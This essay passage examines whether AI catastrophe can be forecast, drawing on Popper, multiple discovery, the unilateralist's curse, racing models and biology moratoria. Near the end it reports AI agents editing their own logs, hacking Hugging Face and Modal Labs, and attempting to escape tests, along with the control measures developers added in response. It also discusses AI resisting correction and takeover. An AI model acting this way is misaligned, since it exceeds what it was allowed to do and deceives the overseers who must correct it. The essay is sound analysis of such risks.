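Masrani was replying to Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of task. Masrani thinks it is a different kind, because climate scientists rely on laws and AI forecasters rely on trends. Laws of nature hold everywhere and always. Astronomers know from the law of gravitation that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and that two of Uranus's moons will collide in about a million years. A trend, however, can stop at any time. If a child grows one foot in its first year and two in its second, we shouldn't expect it to be fifty feet tall at fifty.

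He is right that trends are a weaker basis for prediction, and that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is not a law of nature. But the contrast with climate science is less sharp than he suggests. Physicists can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but not how much people will emit by 2100. That depends partly on whether engineers find cheaper ways to produce clean energy, the sort of discovery Popper said nobody could predict. Climate scientists therefore calculate the warming for several possible levels of emissions. AI forecasters can also make conditional predictions, though they have much less well-tested theory to work with.

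Masrani also allows people to extrapolate trends, as long as they don't extend them arbitrarily far. His argument is therefore much stronger against very long-range forecasts than against shorter ones. For example, he criticizes an estimate that the Milky Way could contain 10⁴⁵ future lives if digital people settled it, which is based on those people living there for ten trillion years. Most forecasts about AI cover a few years or decades, and some trends do last that long, such as Moore's Law, which held for about half a century.

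If it makes no sense to say that AGI will arrive within 50 years, it also makes no sense to say that it won't, because both are forecasts of how knowledge will grow over the same period.

### Knowing that without knowing how

Philosophers have long disputed Popper's reasoning. Peter Urbach examined it in a 1978 article, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* David Gordon makes a simple objection to Popper's key step in *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire. Popper defines future knowledge as something people will know later but do not know now, so by definition nobody has it now. If someone correctly predicts what scientists will come to accept, the prediction doesn't count as future knowledge in Popper's sense.

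Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right that they can't know those answers, but he hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, logic alone doesn't show that the future will bring surprises. Gordon agrees that it will, because it always has. This matters because the dismissal relies only on there being surprises, not on Popper's proof.

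But the surprises do not rule out probabilities. Someone about to toss a coin cannot know which result she will see, but she knows it will be heads or tails, each with a 50% chance. Masrani would not accept this as a model for forecasts about AI. He thinks longtermists use expected values to make guesses look respectable, and he describes the theory behind this as Bayesian statistics "minus the data". His complaint is fair when a probability has no evidence behind it. One can investigate whether that is true of all forecasts about research by checking how past forecasts turned out.

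It also depends on what the forecast is about. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, discusses the batteries of electric cars, which make a convenient example. In 2015 the best model on his list could travel 435 kilometers on one charge. The table shows four things that somebody might have tried to predict about a battery with a range of 600 kilometers:

| Subject of the forecast | Example | Does Popper's argument rule it out? |
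|---|---|---|
| The content of the discovery | The recipe for the new battery | Yes, if the recipe requires a new idea |
| Whether someone will solve the problem | Someone will make such a battery | No |
| When they will solve it | They will make it by 2025 | No, but new ideas or obstacles can easily upset the date |
| What follows if they do | Drivers will stop less often to charge | No, unless the result depends on further discoveries |

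Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of what a discovery will contain. Someone who knew exactly how to build the first superintelligence would already have made the discovery. The AI-risk argument doesn't require that knowledge, but without the design it is hard to say what goals the system would have or how it would respond to correction. People who expect it to resist correction try to avoid this problem by appealing to instrumental convergence, which is supposed to hold for almost any goal and design.

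Forecasts about whether someone will solve a problem need different evidence, and Popper's argument does not show that such evidence is impossible. The evidence might be that the problem is a small extension of one engineers have already solved, or that many groups are working on it, since several people often make the same discovery independently. The battery forecast would have been correct, since Tesla was selling a car with a range of more than 600 kilometers by 2020. We can also be confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics. No known law rules out superintelligence in this way, so it may be possible, but that does not show that anyone will build it.

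It is much harder to predict *when* someone will solve a problem. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. By 1975, nobody was close to having a fusion power plant. Bhabha had good reason to think that fusion could produce energy, because it powers the sun, but he could not know how many obstacles remained. Predicted dates for superintelligence have the same weakness. Masrani mocks the idea that it should arrive around 2040 to 2050, a range he attributes to Nick Bostrom. A forecast should cover a wide range of dates and include some probability that superintelligence never arrives.

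Popper accepted conditional forecasts, which say what would follow if certain conditions held. Yudkowsky and Soares make a forecast of this kind, and it specifies the state of knowledge: they say what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's. Their claim may be false, but it is not a prophecy in Popper's sense. It gives reason for alarm only if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence under those conditions.

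Further discoveries can still affect the consequences, as they did for Malthus. Gradual disempowerment may be especially open to this objection because it could take decades, during which people might invent new ways to keep their influence. In a sudden takeover they would have less time, but the superintelligence would be making its own discoveries. Popper's argument gives us a reason to doubt that anyone could predict its methods, but the result might still be predictable, just as a beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

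### Predicting a way to control AI

If nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee the discovery of a way to make AI safe. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses AI risk because discoveries are unpredictable, but trusts researchers to make AI safe in time.

Agar, a philosopher who thinks the risk is very small, avoids the inconsistency by rejecting the general claim that future scientific knowledge can't be predicted. He accepts that work in AI will probably lead to AGI, and that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. But he thinks it is rational to expect a solution, and concludes that Bostrom was wrong to call for a delay.

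He distinguishes two kinds of unsolved technological problem. Making better batteries was an unsolved problem in 2016, but engineers knew roughly where the answer would come from and could mostly continue what they were already doing. City planners could reasonably assume that future cars would go farther when they chose sites for charging stations. Time travel is a problem of the second kind. Nobody should start building cages in the expectation that somebody will soon bring back a Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, because even if time travel is possible, no existing technology is leading toward it.

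Agar puts the control of superintelligence in the same class as batteries. His main reason is that some tasks have proved surprisingly easy for computers and others surprisingly hard. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it could answer questions about. Agar calls such systems "clumsy agents". He expects AI systems to become better at planning and acting only gradually, which would give people many chances to correct them.

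Agar imagines a computer that is assigned to study the causes of cancer and forms the goal of *giving* people cancer. It knows a lot about the disease but little about people, so it starts telling everyone nearby to smoke more and use sunbeds. Its operators, he says, would soon notice. Agar compares correcting such a machine to raising a child, with the advantage that programmers can rewrite a machine's code. He also expects different AI systems to keep one another in check, as people in a community restrain its dangerous members.

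Some of what Agar expected has happened. The first AI agents were clumsy, they have improved step by step, and people have caught some of them misbehaving, for example by editing their own logs. But nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. And Agar was wrong to expect that programmers could simply rewrite the offending lines of code. Nobody can find such lines in a current model, so developers usually have to train it again and test whether the behavior has changed.

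Controlling AI also differs from improving batteries in how progress can be tested. Engineers can measure a battery's range by driving the car, and a longer range in the test usually means a longer range on the road. Developers have no equivalent test for a superintelligence because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, developers can try their methods only on systems too weak to take over. Progress on today's systems is some evidence that the methods will keep working, but it is much less direct than a test drive.

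Agar's conclusion is also stronger than his argument supports. He says that a rational expectation is not a guarantee. One can rationally expect something with an 80% chance of happening, which leaves a 20% chance of failure. He calls an unfriendly superintelligence "very improbable", but he gives no figure and does not show why a solution being likely makes failure very unlikely.

The solution must also arrive in time. Suppose researchers are certain both to build a superintelligence and to learn how to control one within the next 50 years, and each discovery is equally likely to come at any moment in that period. If the two are independent, superintelligence has a 50% chance of coming first. Agar would deny that they are independent, because he thinks the solution will come from progress in AI and that delaying AI would also delay the solution. That may be true of much safety research,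 which needs advanced systems to study. But it does not show that the solution will come before the danger, and predicting the order of two discoveries requires some idea of when each will happen.

Someone could consistently expect a way to control superintelligence, while refusing to expect superintelligence itself, if they thought that superintelligence required a radically new concept and that control was ordinary engineering. But they would then be making a judgment about two particular problems, rather than applying the rule that nobody can predict discoveries. The judgment would also be odd, because if nobody can yet form the concepts needed to build a superintelligence, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that ordinary engineering will be enough to control it.

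The same test applies to very pessimistic views. MIRI's very high estimate of the risk depends partly on the prediction that researchers will not find a reliable method of control in time. This is also a forecast about future knowledge, and one unexpected idea could prove it wrong.

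## What can be predicted about researchers as a group

A forecast that somebody will make a discovery is easier to support than a forecast that a particular person will. When several people are working toward the same result, any one of them can fail or lose interest without preventing it. Whether anyone builds a superintelligence may therefore be more predictable than what any one researcher decides, if enough people can take each step and they don't all make the same decisions.

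### Simultaneous discovery

The classic evidence that scientists are replaceable comes from discoveries that several people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, beating Elisha Gray by a few hours, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. In 1611 four astronomers in four countries discovered sunspots. *Simultaneous Invention* takes this example from the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, that it doesn't depend on any single inventor, and that nobody can know it in advance. The last conclusion agrees with much of what Popper later wrote about prediction.

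By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected some 260 cases of researchers independently making the same discovery, by (Roughly) Daily's count. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him, so discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. Often the explanation may be that other researchers heard the news and stopped working on the problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also saw a role for genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do so.

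According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. They made the same invention if we describe it as a lamp with a glowing filament, but perhaps not if we include the details of the filament, the vacuum and the wiring. This is a good objection to the claim that particular designs are inevitable. It matters less for the AI-risk argument, which doesn't depend on any particular design.

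A more serious problem is that a list of repeated discoveries doesn't show how many discoveries were made only once. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests about a 2.5% risk of being beaten over a whole project. Of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one independent team. For US patents, the figure is around 0.02%.

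At these rates, the typical discovery is far from inevitable. If a scientist abandons an idea and the chance that anyone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for about that long, and found help only when the Cold War ended and he could ask a Soviet colleague.

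However, scientists concentrate on problems that look important. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years falls to 12%. New Things Under the Sun concludes that science has a lot of redundancy for ideas that people can see will be important, and little for other ideas.

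Superintelligence is about as visible a goal as research has ever had, so we should expect many people to look for ways to build it. But it could require an obscure idea whose importance nobody recognizes until later. Merton also warned that "inevitability" holds only under conditions that are still poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make success likely.

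### At least one of many

The scientists on these lists wanted to make their discoveries. A dangerous step also needs someone who is willing to take it, and here a simple formula is useful. Suppose that N actors could each take the step, and that each has a probability p of doing so. The chance that a given actor refrains is 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so:

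P(at least one takes the step) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, any particular actor will probably refrain, but the chance that at least one of 20 goes ahead is 64%.

This result depends heavily on independence. If all 20 actors consult the same adviser and always do what she recommends, the chance stays at 5%. Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a shared norm holds everyone back, and a 10% chance that it breaks down, after which each actor independently has a 50% chance of going ahead. Each actor's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that anyone acts can never exceed 10%:

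| Number of actors | Independent choices | Shared norm that may break down | Perfectly correlated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 5% |

The formula also affects the argument about long chains. Suppose a chain has five steps, and 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of taking any given step. If each actor had to complete the whole chain alone, the chance that anyone would succeed is about 1 in 160,000. If they publish their results, so that one actor's success at a step lets all 20 attempt the next, the chance is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Where researchers build on one another's work, a critic who multiplies the probabilities for a single laboratory can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands, though secrecy between companies reduces the error.

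### The unilateralist's curse

Members of a group may take a harmful step even if they all want only what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any member can start something that affects the whole group. Each member acts if they estimate that it would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether it happens.

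One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their mathematical model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, an agent wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be good with probability 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose that V is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent has a 16% chance of making the mistake, but the chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and 97% with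 20. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to rise further above V, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if they still disagree afterward, or if the information is itself dangerous.
- Each agent can demand a higher estimate before acting, by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favor. In one worked example, an agent should act only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, and 1 when there are four.
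- They can defer to the group, by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. An agent who can't communicate with the others can act only if most of them would probably approve.

Even letting the tallest person decide for the group would remove the bias toward action, because one person's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that scholars used to be so deferential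 to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch such dangers. He makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

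The unilateralist's curse is not evidence that AI is dangerous, since it does harm only when the initiative is a bad idea. It is also weaker when people make the same mistakes, as AI researchers may, since they read many of the same papers. But it is a reason to doubt that responsible scientists will be enough, because even if nineteen laboratories act responsibly, a twentieth that is equally well-meaning can misjudge the risk and cause a catastrophe.

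The curse can also work in the opposite direction. When a plan needs everyone's consent, the member most pessimistic about it can block it. For example, if a worldwide limit on AI required every major power to agree, the government that thought least of the limit could veto it.

### Racing

AI companies also compete, which gives them reasons to take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Teams also have a level of enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

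Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. Its expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so:

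P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ is less than *en*, and 0 otherwise

If µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0% and 60%. Surprisingly, at full enmity, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they know each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows that the other team is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

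The model is relevant to the premise that developers will deploy systems before they understand them, but it cannot show that anyone will finish the race, because it assumes that somebody does. It also assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams care only about the outcome, not about the law or their reputations. Experiments with people give the basic idea some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a two-person race game turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, though the stakes in a game are much lower than in a real disaster.

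*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the speed of research rather than safety precautions. In its model, a company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier and a better chance at the prize, but bears only part of the added danger. Three racing companies in the model get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

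Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. He then set the strength of competition in his model so that companies would race at that speed. He therefore shows how competition *could* explain fast development, but not that it is strong enough to produce it. His more useful result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. He expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

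Governments can race as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. If several governments reasoned this way, each would add to the total risk.

### The technological completion conjecture

Some philosophers make a much broader prediction. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which says that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. He compares the future to a journey, where it may be hard to say where a traveler will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

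His reason is that neglected problems get easier. Even if nobody funds work on a capability today, better instruments and general knowledge may one day let people develop it with very little effort. Funding decisions would then affect the order in which people develop capabilities, but not which ones they eventually develop.

Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false even if research continues. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, for example because of a permanent and effective ban on superintelligence. The condition that research continues might also fail, for instance if civilization collapsed and never recovered.

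The conjecture is plausible for capabilities that many people want, but it is of limited use in deciding what to do about AI. It has no deadline, so a delay of 500 years would be consistent with it. It also concerns only what people will be able to do, and Bostrom stresses that they may never use a capability they have. Even if the conjecture is true, slowing AI down would still have value, because researchers might learn to control it during the delay.

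### Where these mechanisms fail

The formula for independent actors gives a high probability only when N or p is large. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so N is small. With three companies and a 5% chance each, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 14%. But 5% seems much too low for companies whose stated aim is to build superintelligence. If each had an independent 50% chance of trying and succeeding, the probability would be 88%. A small number of actors is therefore reassuring mainly because it makes agreement and enforcement easier, and the number may grow if training gets cheaper.

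Shared norms make researchers' choices correlated. Scientists who attend the same conferences and need approval from the same journals may all refuse to do something that a few of them would otherwise do. Biologists, for example, have paused research together. Such a norm is much more fragile when newcomers can work without the profession's approval, or when people think their rivals are secretly breaking it.

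An enforceable ban makes everyone it covers less likely to do the forbidden work. It works best when the work is expensive and easy to see, such as running a large data center, and worst when a few people can do it with ordinary computers. Even a partial ban may be worthwhile. If each of 20 independent actors has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If 17 of them obey a ban completely, that chance falls to 14%.

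Companies gain from more capable systems and from spending less time on tests, so competition supports the premises about building and deploying advanced AI. It does not support the premises that such systems would have harmful goals or defeat human attempts to stop them. No company would gain from an AI that escaped its control, so we cannot infer from competition that companies will try to build one.

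### When AI systems do the research

So far the researchers have been people. As AI systems take over the research, fewer steps require a human decision, and people may end up deciding only whether to start a project, how many chips to give it and when to stop.

The formula leaves out a safeguard that AI could remove. One executive can start a large project, but many engineers have to cooperate for it to continue, and enough of them could halt it by refusing to work. If AI systems can replace those engineers, their refusal no longer stops the project. Fewer people may then be able to obstruct a dangerous project, even if the number who can launch one stays the same.

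People would also have less time to react. In Gan's scenario, the improving systems make research ten times as fast with the same amount of computing power, and the second half of the progress takes about three of the 18 months. These are assumptions, and slow physical experiments or a shortage of chips could prevent such a speedup. But if it happened, half of the progress might occur between two meetings of a board that met every three months.

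The AI systems' choices would probably be more correlated than human researchers', since companies can run thousands of copies of one model. The copies may all overlook the same idea or misjudge the same risk, so asking one copy to check another's work offers less protection than asking a second person.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play a race game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 unit and an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 but carries a growing risk of a setback. The models followed more extreme policies than human players, whose choices varied more. This is a reason not to assume that such models would reproduce the variety of human judgment, although it doesn't show how they would behave if they were running a real laboratory.

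Automating research could make some of the future easier to forecast, because progress would depend less on individual scientists' ideas and more on decisions about data centers and research budgets, which are few, large and often public. It would also make the outcome depend more on how AI systems behave, which may be harder to predict than human behavior. But the objection that every step requires a further human choice would apply to fewer and fewer steps. A critic who still relied on it would have to predict that people will keep making those choices themselves, even when leaving them to AI is faster and cheaper.

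## What scientists did when a slope was predicted

People have warned researchers in several fields that their work would lead to disaster, so we can look at what those researchers did next. As discussed earlier, somebody will probably take a dangerous step if enough people can, but checkpoints along the way may let people notice the danger and stop. Both have happened. Whether people took the later steps is also a separate question from whether those steps did the harm that others had feared.

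### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the kinds of experiment that most worried the group.

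As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The next year the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

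The first step was joining DNA from two species, and people feared that later steps would lead to a new epidemic. Many researchers took those later steps, and by 1982 regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria. No epidemic followed, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as most of the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

The moratorium probably held because it required so little. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on the same funders, and everyone expected to resume soon. The pause lasted about seven months. The blog essay *On AI Doom* calls the episode a showcase of good practice, though it adds that hardly anyone feared extinction.

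Asilomar is good evidence that a whole field can hold back for a while, even when any member could gain by going first. It is weaker evidence about permanent restraint, or about people outside the field's influence. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons program to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering. The biologists at Asilomar had left biological weapons off their agenda.

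### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people predicted that somebody would soon clone a human. Nearly thirty years later, there is no confirmed case. In 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious sect, said it had produced a cloned girl but never offered proof.

Scientists did take some of the steps in between. In 2013 a team in Oregon made cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys. They stopped short of putting a cloned human embryo into a womb. That forbidden step is unusually easy to recognize, so researchers could work on cloned embryos in the laboratory with little doubt about where the limit was.

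The law is only part of the explanation. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have also banned it, but the United States has no federal ban. Safety was probably more important. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and the Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos into 21 monkeys to get two healthy infants. A doctor with similar results in humans would cause many miscarriages and perhaps the deaths of several babies. Few patients would want to take part, because most people who can't have children naturally can use ordinary fertility treatment or a donor.

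Clonaid's announcement suggests that some people were willing to clone a human. They may have lacked the skill, and those who had it had little reason to try. A forecaster who counted only the laboratories with suitable equipment would have expected a cloned child long ago.

### Mitochondrial donation and "designer babies"

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause painful and often fatal diseases. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with an egg from a donor whose mitochondria are healthy. The child has genetic material from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children.

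On February 3, 2015, the House of Commons voted to allow the technique, and Britain became the first country to legalize it. Opponents called it the first step toward "designer babies", children whose parents choose their traits. As Walton reports, The Economist replied that this was "as weak as any other slippery slope argument", because approving one procedure doesn't mean automatically approving others. Walton considered the exchange a stalemate, since the opponents hadn't said what steps would lead from the technique to designer babies.

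Some of the predicted steps have since happened, but few of them in Britain. The regulator there approves mitochondrial donation separately for each patient, and only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born through the technique, all healthy at the time. British law still forbids starting a pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been edited.

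Other countries set different limits or none. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have used similar methods to treat infertility in women with no mitochondrial disease. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of embryos that would become children before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done this with twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born in 2019. His decision to go ahead is much what the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect.

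The punishment of He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, seems to have discouraged others. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made such experiments an explicit crime. The biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for more gene-edited babies in 2019, but Russia's health ministry called them premature, and no births are known to have followed.

Meanwhile, companies found a legal way to offer parents a choice without editing embryos. They use genetic tests to compare embryos a couple has already made through fertility treatment. In 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began selling such comparisons for $5,999, covering height and predicted intelligence as well as diseases. A competitor, Herasight, charged up to $50,000. Choosing among a handful of embryos can change the odds of such traits only modestly, so "designer babies" is still an exaggeration.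 But these companies do sell parents a choice of nonmedical traits, as many opponents of the 2015 vote feared.

Embryo editing has attracted investors too. Preventive, a company founded in 2025 to study whether embryos can be edited safely, raised $30 million. Another new company, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to correct disease genes in embryos. Both say they are interested in preventing disease. Since 2015, however, Congress has barred the U.S. Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

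The opponents of the British vote therefore predicted the direction of events better than The Economist's reply might suggest. But they argued that the vote would *cause* the slide, and there is little sign that it did. He Jiankui used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists had developed by 2012 for other reasons. The American companies depend on cheap DNA sequencing and on large databases that link genes to traits, and they developed in a country where mitochondrial donation is effectively illegal. If Parliament had voted no, nearly all of this would probably have happened anyway, so the vote added little to a real risk.

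The vote might still have had some influence, for example by making people more comfortable with inherited genetic changes. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some couples in Britain were using an apparent legal loophole to send their embryos' genetic data to an American company for ranking. But the couples obtained this data under data protection law, not the rules on mitochondrial donation.

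### Mirror life

Scientists sometimes warn about a dangerous step before anyone can take it. Many molecules in living things occur in only one of two forms, which mirror each other like left and right gloves. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form, and a few biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. They feared that the bacteria could infect people, animals and plants because immune systems would fail to recognize them, and that natural predators would not attack them. They thought building one would take at least ten more years. Some of the scientists had worked toward mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that part of her research.

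Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria. They broadly supported never creating one, but agreed less about where research should stop before that point. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The hardest question concerned a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make such drugs easier to produce, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror cell.

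Researchers described this slippery slope in detail while all of them could still stop. Their response is encouraging, but nobody has had to give up much yet. No company was about to sell a mirror bacterium, and few careers depended on making one. We can't tell from the absence of mirror bacteria whether the warning worked, because the scientists didn't expect anyone to be able to make them yet. A harder test would come if a mirror ribosome turned out to be profitable.

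### AI developers and the rule of isolation

People who worried about advanced AI used to discuss keeping it cut off from the world except for a narrow channel to its operators. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2023) summarized the older advice as four rules for powerful AI: don't teach it to write code, don't connect it to the internet, don't let outside programmers build it into their own software, and don't start an arms race. He concluded that the industry had broken all four.

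These were mostly recommendations from outsiders, so the companies hadn't broken a promise. The advice also didn't specify how powerful an AI had to be before the rules applied. Early chatbots were too weak to do much harm online, and each new model was only somewhat better than the last, so there was never an obvious moment to start isolating them. Walton describes this kind of gray zone. Companies let their assistants search the web and run programs because this made them far more useful to customers than assistants that could only talk.

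Language models gained new abilities quickly. Anthropic (2026) writes that they were "essentially chat interfaces" in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out multi-step tasks. By July 2026 the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

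Developers have since added a few restrictions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after incidents with its own models, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. OpenAI added monitoring that automatically pauses a run if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. The companies could therefore still restrict their systems. But these measures apply to tests and internal work, and customers still use agents connected to the internet.

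### Promises to pause

Some developers also made promises about when they would stop. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level would require, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI.

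The promise always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a broader exception for when any competitor was about to reach one of the dangerous levels without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think Anthropic still let people believe the commitment was binding.

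On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do useful safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

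Anthropic gave other reasons. Its researchers often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they could help someone make a weapon. By the time slower laboratory studies ended, more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could yet achieve the strongest level of security against theft, which Anthropic might eventually have needed.

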